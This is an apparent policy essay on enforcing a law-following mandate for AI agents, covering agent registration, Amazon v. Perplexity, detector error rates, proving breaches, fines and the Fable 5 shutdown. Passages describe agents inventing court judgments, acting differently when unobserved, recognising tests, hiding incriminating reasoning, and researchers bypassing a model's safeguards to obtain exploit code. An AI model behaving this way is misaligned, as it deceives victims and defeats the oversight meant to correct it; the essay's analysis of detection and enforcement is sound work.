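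Agents could also refuse to deal with other agents that lack a valid registration. This practice could spread quickly, because one developer's update would reach all its customers. But the agents in the July incident exchanged tens of thousands of messages even though OpenAI intended to keep them apart, so it would be unwise to rely on an agent's own judgement to refuse. Ordinary software that checks signatures before a message reaches the agent would be more dependable. A henchman's operator could remove that software from their own agent, but the software on other agents would still check the henchman's messages.

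The most drastic proposal is to make chips that run only certified agents, by checking a model's digital signature before running it, much as a games console checks that a game is authorised. This could stop an operator whom nobody had identified. But a signature on a model's weights would not guarantee that the finished agent follows the law. Developers constantly alter weights in ordinary research, and each altered version would need a new signature or an exemption. Chips already in use would lack the check, and whoever controlled the signatures could decide which software people may run. That is far too much power for the benefit when the mandate covers shopping and debt collection, though it might be easier to justify for a small number of very dangerous systems.

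### Amazon v. Perplexity

Platforms have the most direct view of what an agent does, but US law is unsettled on what they can do in court about an agent that does not identify itself. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. With a user's permission, the assistant browses and buys from the user's password-protected Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

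Amazon had told Perplexity before the browser's release that its AI products could not use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to include a "user-agent string", a label in each request that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A company that expects a store to block its agent has a reason not to identify it.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which both target unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. The court took the view that Amazon had not authorised the access and that users' permission made no difference. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its federal claim. The judges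 treated the user as the person who "accessed" Amazon.

The appeals court also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The judges based their decision only on the evidence so far, and Retail Insight Network reports that they did not set broader principles for AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

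*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, so platforms can still use technical means to keep agents out.

A legislature would have to create a duty for agents to identify themselves, because regulators can't assume that American hacking law already imposes one. The legislature should pair that duty with some protection against arbitrary exclusion. Amazon, for example, sells its own goods and has a commercial interest in how people shop, so it should not be completely free to decide which agents may compete for its customers' attention. The right of appeal in Warner's draft is one possible model. With that protection, honest providers would have less reason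 to conceal their agents, so concealment would be better evidence of bad intent.

### What happened when phone companies had to refuse calls

The United States already relies on companies to enforce a register by refusing traffic from companies that are not on it. Phone companies must file with the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Robocall Mitigation Database a plan for preventing illegal automated calls. Since 28 September 2021, phone companies have had to block calls they receive directly from a company missing from the database. An agent register that platforms had to check would work similarly.

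Getting companies into the database was easier than checking what they filed. The FCC did not remove its first company until November 2022. In October 2023 it threatened to remove 20 more because they had not filed proper plans, and one of the documents it had received was a printer test page. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed more than 1,200 in August 2025. A removed company needs the FCC's permission to file again.

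The database's effect on robocalls is unclear. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from about 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. But during the same period phone companies began authenticating caller IDs and regulators took action against several large calling operations, so the drop cannot be credited to the database alone. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received slightly more robocalls in 2024 than in 2021, over 50 billion in each year, though its count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders.

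This record suggests that mandatory refusal can exclude many companies at once, but only if somebody reads the filings and acts quickly on bad ones. Agents would probably be harder to exclude than phone companies. A call has to enter the phone network through a company, and the next company can see which one passed it on, whereas an agent can enter a website through an ordinary browser.

### Error rates, automatic blocking and appeals

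If an agent signs its requests, a platform can look up its registration with very few errors. Agents that pretend to be people are harder to identify, because the platform has to guess from behaviour such as typing speed or the order in which a visitor opens pages. If a detector examines 1,000,000 sessions, catches 95% of those from unregistered agents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unregistered agents are.

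| | 5% of sessions unregistered | 0.5% of sessions unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions from unregistered agents | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 47,500 | 4,750 |
| Unregistered agents missed | 2,500 | 250 |
| False flags | 19,000 | 19,900 |
| Share of flags that are false | 29% | 81% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. When unregistered agents are rare, almost everyone the detector examines is innocent, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. To keep false flags to 5% of all flags in the right-hand column, the platform would have to cut the rate of wrongly flagged sessions from 2% to about 0.025%.

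Automatic blocking becomes harder to justify as enforcement succeeds. Honest operators register and careless ones leave, so unregistered agents become rarer, and those that remain are probably better at hiding. If the detector caught only 60% of them at the lower rate, 87% of its flags would be false. A regulator that judged platforms by how many sessions they blocked would reward them for these mistakes.

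A person wrongly flagged as an AI agent may be unable to make a purchase, book a medical appointment or access a bank account. People who use screen readers or other assistive software may be at particular risk, because their sessions can look automated. Platforms should therefore block automatically only on the basis of facts they can check directly, such as a revoked registration or an invalid signature. A flag based on behaviour should lead to a further check.

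Suppose the platform asks everyone it flags to show a valid registration or confirm that they are human. If 98% of those wrongly flagged pass, and 5% of the unregistered agents get through by cheating, the platform would block about 4,500 unregistered sessions and 400 legitimate ones at the lower rate. About 8% of the blocks would then be mistaken, compared with 81% if it had acted on the flags alone. The improvement will be smaller if people fail both checks for the same reason, such as using unusual software.

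The further check also makes it practical to hear appeals. If the million sessions all took place in one day and each flag took 15 minutes to review, the 24,650 flags at the lower rate would need about 770 people working eight-hour days. After the further check, about 150 people could hear an appeal from everyone still blocked. A legislature could require platforms to give their reasons at once and restore access if they haven't decided an appeal within a day, except where there is evidence of an attack or fraud. If the platform offers a competing agent, someone independent of the platform should hear the appeal.

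## Proving a breach and setting the penalty

Once a regulator has traced the false threat to the gym chain's debt-collection agent, it can probably show that the message was unlawful. To prove a breach of the mandate, it also needs evidence about the agent's design.

### From an unlawful message to a lawless design

The action logs show what the agent did before it wrote to the former member. If it searched court records and mistook another person's judgment for hers, it probably made an error. If it searched, found nothing and told her there was a judgment anyway, the regulator has some evidence that the agent is a henchman.

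The agent's instructions help show what it had reason to believe. When Company B told it to mention a court judgment in every final reminder, the agent may have assumed the judgment existed. Anyone can accidentally deceive a law-following agent, so that message is stronger evidence of B's carelessness than of a flaw in the agent's design. The evidence against the design is stronger if the agent obeyed a manager at Company C who ordered it to frighten people.

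The agent's written reasoning may help too. Participants at the 2025 Cambridge workshop discussed ways to record it, since courts need to know why an agent acted to assign liability, and victims need to know to contest a decision. In their Fordham article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could distinguish an agent's good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. One option they consider is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. An investigator could look for the same distinction in the logs. If an agent considering a threat against a debtor asks whether it amounts to extortion, the agent may be law-following even if it gets the answer wrong, but if it asks only whether the debtor is likely to complain, it probably isn't. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning,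 because a model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its behaviour.

Investigators can also put thousands of copies of an agent in the same situation and change one detail, which is impossible with a human suspect. They might tell 10,000 copies that a lawyer reviews every message and another 10,000 that nobody does. If 3 copies in the first group and 140 in the second invent a judgment, the agent is responding to the chance of getting caught, as a henchman would. Similar results in both groups would be harder to interpret, since the agent might have recognised the test and behaved well throughout.

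This experiment requires the model version, instructions and tools that the agent had at the time of the alleged breach. Providers often change all of these, so a mandate should require them to preserve a working copy of the agent as soon as they learn of a serious complaint.

### How many incidents prove a breach

A regulator that hears mainly from victims can easily mistake chance for bad design. Under the earlier hypothetical standard, an agent may commit no more than one unlawful act per 100,000 tasks. If B has 300 customers and each gives its agent 5,000 tasks, a compliant agent would commit two or more unlawful acts for the gym chain only about once in 830 times. The chain's two false threats are weaker evidence of a breach than this figure suggests, because the regulator is investigating the chain in response to complaints, and there is a 30% chance that a compliant agent would commit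 two or more unlawful acts for at least one of the 300 customers.

The regulator should instead count unlawful acts across all 1.5 million tasks. A compliant agent would average 15 and would be very unlikely to reach 40 by chance. For this, a mandate would have to require B to collect incident reports from every customer. Even then, the count would be too low, because many unlawful acts will go unnoticed.

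Testing also takes a large sample. An examiner would have to observe about 300,000 independent tasks without an unlawful act to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Routine tasks would make this test too easy, because most of them give an agent no reason to break the law. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues adds that test questions may leak into a model's training data, and that developers may game the score.

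The workshop report also describes a proposal to treat an AI's behavior as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the overall rate for humans and AIs doing the same kind of task. A court could apply this test without knowing the agent's reasoning. But for debt collection, the test would require injury figures for human collectors, which may not exist. As agents took over the work, they would increasingly be compared with one another, and if most were lawless, an average one would pass. A regulator enforcing a mandate would do better to set a fixed maximum injury rate for each kind of task and revise it as the technology improves.

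### Inferring intent or doing without it

Many offences depend on a state of mind; a person who repeats a false statement in good faith, for example, does not commit fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a court should apply such laws to an AI agent. They suggest that negligence may sometimes be harder to establish than intent. This is plausible, because an agent's logs may contain an explicit plan to deceive, whereas a finding of negligence requires a standard of care for agents.

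A court could infer an AI agent's intent from its conduct, as it does with people. For example, an agent that searched for a court judgment, found none and invented one acted like someone who meant to deceive. The court would have to decide whether the agent's actions fit an intent to deceive better than they fit a mistake, but it would not have to decide whether the agent has a mind.

New York has taken a related approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The definition applies only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property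 damage, so it would not cover a bullying debt collector. The wording avoids calling a model a criminal, but someone still has to decide what the imagined human knew, because taking money by making a false statement is not theft if the speaker believed the statement.

A legislature can remove the need to prove intent by prohibiting the act itself. For example, it could forbid agents to tell anyone that a court has issued a judgment when it has not. This would work well for specific acts punished by moderate civil fines. It would be unfair to impose prison or very heavy fines this way, and those penalties should require the enforcer to prove what a human knew or recklessly ignored.

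The human's knowledge matters in any case under the sample duties for developers and users. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a careless developer to an employer who puts an employee with known dangerous propensities in a position to injure someone. The best evidence against Company A would therefore be that it saw its model invent judgments in a test, then released the model unchanged.

### Getting the evidence from the company

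The company under investigation holds most of this evidence. In 2026 the FTC demanded documents and testimony from AI companies in its investigations, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Documents can show that staff knew about a fault, and taking testimony lets investigators ask who read the warning about it and why the company went ahead anyway. The FTC is enforcing consumer protection law, but a regulator enforcing a law-following mandate would also need the power to demand both.

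It would also need the agent itself. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to obtain access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Commission's procedural rules cover the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts. According to the law firm CMS, the draft rules would have let the Commission demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that host a model. Weights alone would not be enough to repeat the experiment on the gym chain's agent, because B's instructions and tools are part of its design.

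A law-following mandate should set the same maximum fine for obstructing an investigation as for the breach itself, because a company may prefer to obstruct if that carries the lower penalty. Article 101 of the AI Act does this for providers of general-purpose models who refuse access or supply misleading information (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

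### Fines in force and fines proposed

The following fines show what legislators have been willing to impose on AI companies, though none is for breaching a law-following mandate.

| Rule | Breach | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | In force |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Most other duties of system providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | In force, but high-risk duties begin in December 2027 |
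| AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | In force |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | In force |
| RAISE Act | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, departure from the developer's own safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Begins 1 January 2027 |
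| FTC rules | Knowing violation | $53,088 per violation | In force |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Violation of the Act | $53,088 per affected user | Proposal |

The maximum European fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99, whose figures here come from the 2024 text, sets the maximum at the lower amount. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), which includes the July amendments, confirms the 3% limit for model providers. Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

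New York's limits are much lower. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but only from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the original limits were ten times higher. The amendment brought them closer to California's limit of $1 million per violation. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 over a year, which a large developer could treat as a fee for staying off the list.

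Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department can demand more reports, but the statute sets the limits on fines. New York is also hiring people to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, a week after the department opened its registration portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

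### Fines per affected user

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would produce far larger fines. It would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule and count each affected user separately. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) gives the FTC's maximum as $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explains that it kept its 2025 levels on guidance from the White House budget office because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026. The FTC's figure has not changed either. If an agent's violation affected 10,000 users, the provider's maximum exposure would be:

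10,000 × $53,088 = $530,880,000

The provider would probably pay much less. For breaches of its rules, the FTC must show that a company acted knowingly or that the violation should have been obvious, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains. Courts must also consider the company's culpability and ability to pay. Without such discretion, the formula would expose the provider to an absurd fine of about $531 billion for a fault in the records of 10 million users.

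The formula is also wrong for a law-following mandate because it counts an agent's users. A mandate should count the people the agent wronged, whether or not they were its users. If the debt-collection agent cheated 10,000 former gym members, its only user would be the gym chain, and under a strict reading of the draft there might be only one violation, worth $53,088.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

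A company that considers only money will compare its gain from a breach with the fine it expects to pay. If *g* is the gain, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. The breach doesn't pay as long as:

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g* / *p*

Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion would gain €40 million by selling an agent that breaks the law for its customers. The regulator has a 10% chance of catching it, and the law limits fines to 3% of turnover, or €60 million. The expected fine is therefore at most €6 million, which leaves the company at least €34 million ahead on average. To deter the company under that limit, the regulator would have to catch two in three such breaches. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be €400 million, or 20% of turnover.

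| Sanction | Largest loss if caught | Expected loss at 10% detection | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €60 million | €6 million | 67% |
| 3% of turnover, and the company gives up its gain | €100 million | €10 million | 40% |
| 7% of turnover | €140 million | €14 million | 29% |
| 20% of turnover | €400 million | €40 million | 10% |

New York's caps on fines could not deter this company even if the regulator caught every breach. The attorney general would have to prove 14 separate violations, and win the maximum fine for each, before the fines totaled $40 million.

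The calculation leaves out some reasons to comply, such as the risk of losing customers after a scandal and many managers' reluctance to break the law at all. It also leaves out factors that weaken the deterrent, since courts seldom impose the maximum fine and the manager who profits from a breach may have left before the fine arrives. The value of *p* is a guess, because nobody knows how many breaches remain hidden. Even so, moderate errors in these assumptions would not close the gap between €6 million and €40 million.

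Raising the limit on fines would help, especially if the law allowed a multiple of the company's gain where that exceeded the percentage of turnover. But judges may hesitate to impose a fine that would close a large employer, and defendants will fight it harder. Both reduce *p*. Better detection does not have this drawback. If the regulator caught 20% of breaches instead of 10%, the necessary fine would fall from €400 million to €200 million. Money spent on investigators, tests and protection for whistleblowers may therefore achieve more than raising the maximum again.

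### Remedies besides fines

A one-off fine gives a company little reason to stop a breach that is still making money. Courts can order it to stop and then penalise each further day. Under the FTC's rules, each day of continuing disobedience of a final order counts as a separate offence, so the maximum penalty is about $19.4 million a year. The EU's Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers to impose periodic penalty payments, and also let it accept binding commitments from providers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These measures suit faults that a company can fix, such as missing safeguards, and are less drastic than ordering it to withdraw the system.

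Private lawsuits can supplement public fines. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest punitive damages against reckless developers, and the deterrence condition gives a reason for them. If only one victim in ten sues successfully, a developer that pays ordinary compensation bears about a tenth of the harm it causes. A court could correct for this by awarding the former gym member $9,000 for her $900 loss. Traditional tort law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses, so O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest extending negligence law to cover them when an agent causes them by acting unlawfully.

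Civil penalties that don't require harm would cover breaches that nobody can sue over. If an agent breaks into a competitor's files and finds nothing useful, it has caused no obvious loss, but a regulator that waits for a worse result may regret it. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow such a penalty when a henchman violates a legal duty. A legislature could go further and penalise the supply of a proven henchman before it has violated anything, though the evidence would have to come entirely from tests and the company's own documents.

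A legislature could also make contracts obtained by a henchman voidable, meaning that the other party could cancel them. American law already lets people cancel a contract if they agreed to it because of a fraudulent or material misrepresentation that they were justified in relying on. Such a misrepresentation will usually be easier to prove than an agent's design. The new rule would matter when the agent used illegal means other than lying. For instance, an agent negotiating to buy a house might break into the seller's email and learn the lowest price she would accept. Even if she never relied on a false statement, she could cancel the sale under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal.

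Cancelling contracts protects victims without requiring the regulator to act, but it is a weak deterrent. If losing the contract is the only penalty, a henchman's principal keeps the gain when the victim doesn't find out and is no worse off than before when she does. The rule would also need to protect third parties, such as a family that has since bought the house in good faith.

### Defendants who cannot pay

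A company can't lose more money than it has. If its assets are worth *W*, the deterrence condition becomes *p* × (the smaller of *F* and *W*) ≥ *g*. A start-up with €2 million in assets and a 10% chance of getting caught has an expected loss of at most €200,000, however large the fine. Any breach that would earn its owners more than that is worth the risk, and they may be able to move the profits out before the regulator acts.

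Article 99's leniency towards small companies makes the problem worse. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would face a maximum fine of €30,000 for most breaches, and an expected fine of €3,000. The rule reasonably protects small firms from ruin after an honest mistake, but a small firm can now run an agent capable of great harm. A mandate could keep the lower maximum for careless breaches and remove it for deliberate ones.

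Someone else could be made to cover a penalty that the company can't pay. The AI LEAD Act's rule on deployers does this when a developer is insolvent, and a surety bond would arrange the cover in advance. But if a start-up could gain €1 million from a breach with a 10% chance of detection, the bond would have to be €10 million to deter it, which few start-ups could afford. It would often be cheaper to limit what the agent can gain, for example by capping its payments until it has a good record.

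Fines or bans for the individuals who approved the breach would also help, if the regulator can identify them. New York's RAISE Act offers a partial model. It requires a large private developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. The Act does not require this of small companies, where the information would be more useful because their owners can more easily close one company and start another.

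Governments can always pay a fine, but the money comes from taxpayers, and the official who chose the agent may lose nothing. The 2024 text of Article 99 leaves each EU member state to decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that Congress let people harmed by a federal AI henchman sue the government, without the immunities that block similar suits over human officials. They also suggest that courts set aside regulatory directives that such agents issued or substantially produced. An agency that wants courts to uphold its directives would then have a reason to check its agents, whatever the effect on its budget.

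### Whether heavy fines discourage logging and reporting

Proof depends heavily on the records companies keep about their own agents, and larger fines make those records riskier to keep. Suppose complete logs would raise the €2 billion company's chance of detection from 10% to 40%. Its expected fine would rise from €6 million to €24 million, so keeping poor logs would save it €18 million on average. The company might also stop testing for faults, because the test reports could be used as evidence against it.

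The usual response is to require logging and penalise missing logs, which inspectors can find much more easily than a hidden crime. If they found them missing half the time, a separate fine of €36 million would cancel the company's saving. A court could also presume that any missing logs the law required would have supported the regulator's case. This presumption should not apply to small operators who lose records through an ordinary technical failure. Otherwise, a court could find that a hobbyist broke the law just because a disk failed.

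Compulsory logs do not ensure that anyone reports what is in them. A company that discovers its own breach faces an expected fine of €6 million if it stays silent, so it will report voluntarily only if doing so costs less, which requires a discount of at least 90% on the full €60 million fine. With that discount, a company that kept its €40 million gain could break the law, confess and still profit. But if it has to give up the gain, confessing costs at least €40 million, compared with an expected €10 million for staying silent.

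Leniency will therefore do little to make deliberate offenders confess, but it can work for companies that discover a fault from which they have earned little. If the gain was only €1 million, silence would cost the company an expected €6.1 million, so it would do better to report as long as the reduced fine was below €5.1 million. A mandate should offer the reduced fine only to companies that report promptly, repair the agent and compensate its victims. The 2024 text of Article 99 already requires authorities to consider whether a company notified them of the infringement, but it does not guarantee any particular reduction.

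New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which removes one reason to hide an incident. But the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue. A developer that expects an incident to lead to hundreds of millions of dollars in damages may also prefer to risk a $1 million fine for not reporting it. The penalty for failing to report therefore has to grow with the seriousness of the incident.

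Another part of the RAISE Act may discourage ambitious safety promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can penalise them for departing from it, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The Act lists subjects that every framework must cover in detail but sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. A law-following mandate would be less vulnerable to this problem if the legislature or regulator wrote the standard itself.

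Fining companies for what their agents write in their reasoning would be a mistake, because developers could avoid the fines by training agents to leave out incriminating thoughts. The agents might then go on breaking the law with less evidence in the logs. Investigators should be free to use written reasoning to interpret what an agent did, but the size of the fine should depend on the agent's conduct and on what the people responsible for it knew.

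## Withdrawing a noncompliant system from the market

A regulator needs the power to limit or stop an agent, because a fine does not protect the people the agent will wrong if it keeps running.

A restriction limits what a system may do or who may use it, and a suspension stops it temporarily. The EU's AI Act defines the two stronger measures, withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from being supplied to anyone else. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and involves returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them.

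| Measure | Hosted model | Agent built on it | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer blocks a function or a group of customers | The supplier removes a tool or permission | New licence terms, which the holder can ignore |
| Suspension | The developer switches off access for a time | The agent stops or moves to another model | Downloads pause, but existing copies still run |
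| Withdrawal | The developer accepts no new customers | The supplier stops selling the agent | Official downloads end |
| Recall | Existing customers lose access too | The supplier disables every deployment | Holders must delete their copies, but nobody can be sure they have |

These terms come from product law, which legislators wrote for physical goods, and they fit hosted models badly. Customers use a hosted model over the internet and have nothing to send back. One could also argue that the developer supplies the model again with every answer, in which case a withdrawal would cut off existing customers as well as new ones. An order should therefore specify which customers lose access to which version, and when.

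Shutting down a hosted model also stops every agent built on it, unless the agent's supplier has arranged a substitute. But a regulator can stop Company B's debt-collection agent without affecting anyone else who uses Company A's model. If the fault lies in B's instructions, an order against A would disrupt thousands of other businesses because of B's mistake.

### The EU procedure for AI systems

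Article 79 of the AI Act sets out how national authorities deal with risky systems. In the 2024 text, the procedure runs in this order:

1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act. The companies involved must cooperate.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days.
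3. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the company does too little, the authority takes provisional measures in its own country. It can prohibit or restrict supply, or withdraw or recall the system. It then sends the Commission and other member states its evidence and the company's arguments.
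5. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other member states must restrict the system too.
6. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

The EU's general law on market surveillance adds a right to be heard. A company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority adopts a measure. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible. Whenever it adopts a measure, the authority must give exact reasons and explain how to appeal.

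This procedure would need a new legal ground to enforce a law-following mandate. B's agent cheated a former gym member out of $900, which may not count as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Even if it did, the Act imposes few duties on agents that are not high-risk, so B might not have breached it. Article 82 lets authorities act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if those systems are classed as high-risk.

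### The EU procedure for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 93 gives the Commission similar powers with much less procedure. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk in the EU. Under the 2024 text, restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate".

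The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider of one of the most capable models can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no deadlines. Although the Commission formally makes a "request", it can fine a provider that ignores one. The provider has the same right to be heard as under Article 79.

No authority appears to have publicly used either article against an AI agent by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the powers are only months old and the high-risk duties have not yet begun. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action against agents. For example, if one company's model caused another company's agent to break the law, the national authority might have to wait for the AI Office to deal with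 the model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence of how quickly a government can get a hosted model switched off comes from a case in the United States. The government was worried about what users could make the model do, and the case did not involve a law-following mandate.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

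On Friday 12 June, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove both models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access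 to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all its customers to ensure compliance. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Before drafting an order, a regulator should therefore find out which users or functions the company can separate. Otherwise, a restriction on some users may become a shutdown for all of them.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch. But switching takes work when other software depends on a model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for indirect connections, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model and suppliers that might still route requests to a suspended one. It also advised them to check whether contracts, data rules or validation procedures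 required a review before switching to a substitute.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Customers of the big cloud companies regained access to it soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

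Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic redirected those to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious bypasses.

### The dispute over the order

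The government says it had credible evidence of danger and tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which also gives Anthropic's account). A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" (cited in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He added that this type of letter didn't need the usual sign-off from other departments.

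Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, but its tests are specific enough for others to check, whereas the government has not published its assessment. On the public evidence, the fault did not justify cutting everyone off. The government might have had better evidence in secret, which is a reason to let a judge see it.

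The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick's letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the model itself. Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible on its face, and clearest for the model's weights, but the weights never left Anthropic's control when customers used the model.

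Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to the order's secrecy and surprise as much as to its legal basis. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government, and developers had no earlier rule to plan around. Frazier also argues that the government should have treated other companies' models with similar abilities the same way. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, as *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) describes, and some observers suspected retaliation. A White House official told Axios that the matters were unrelated, but without published criteria, outsiders had little way to check.

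The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* proposes a notice period, an appeal and criteria for restricting a model. The government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The export-control bureau would only enforce the finding. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

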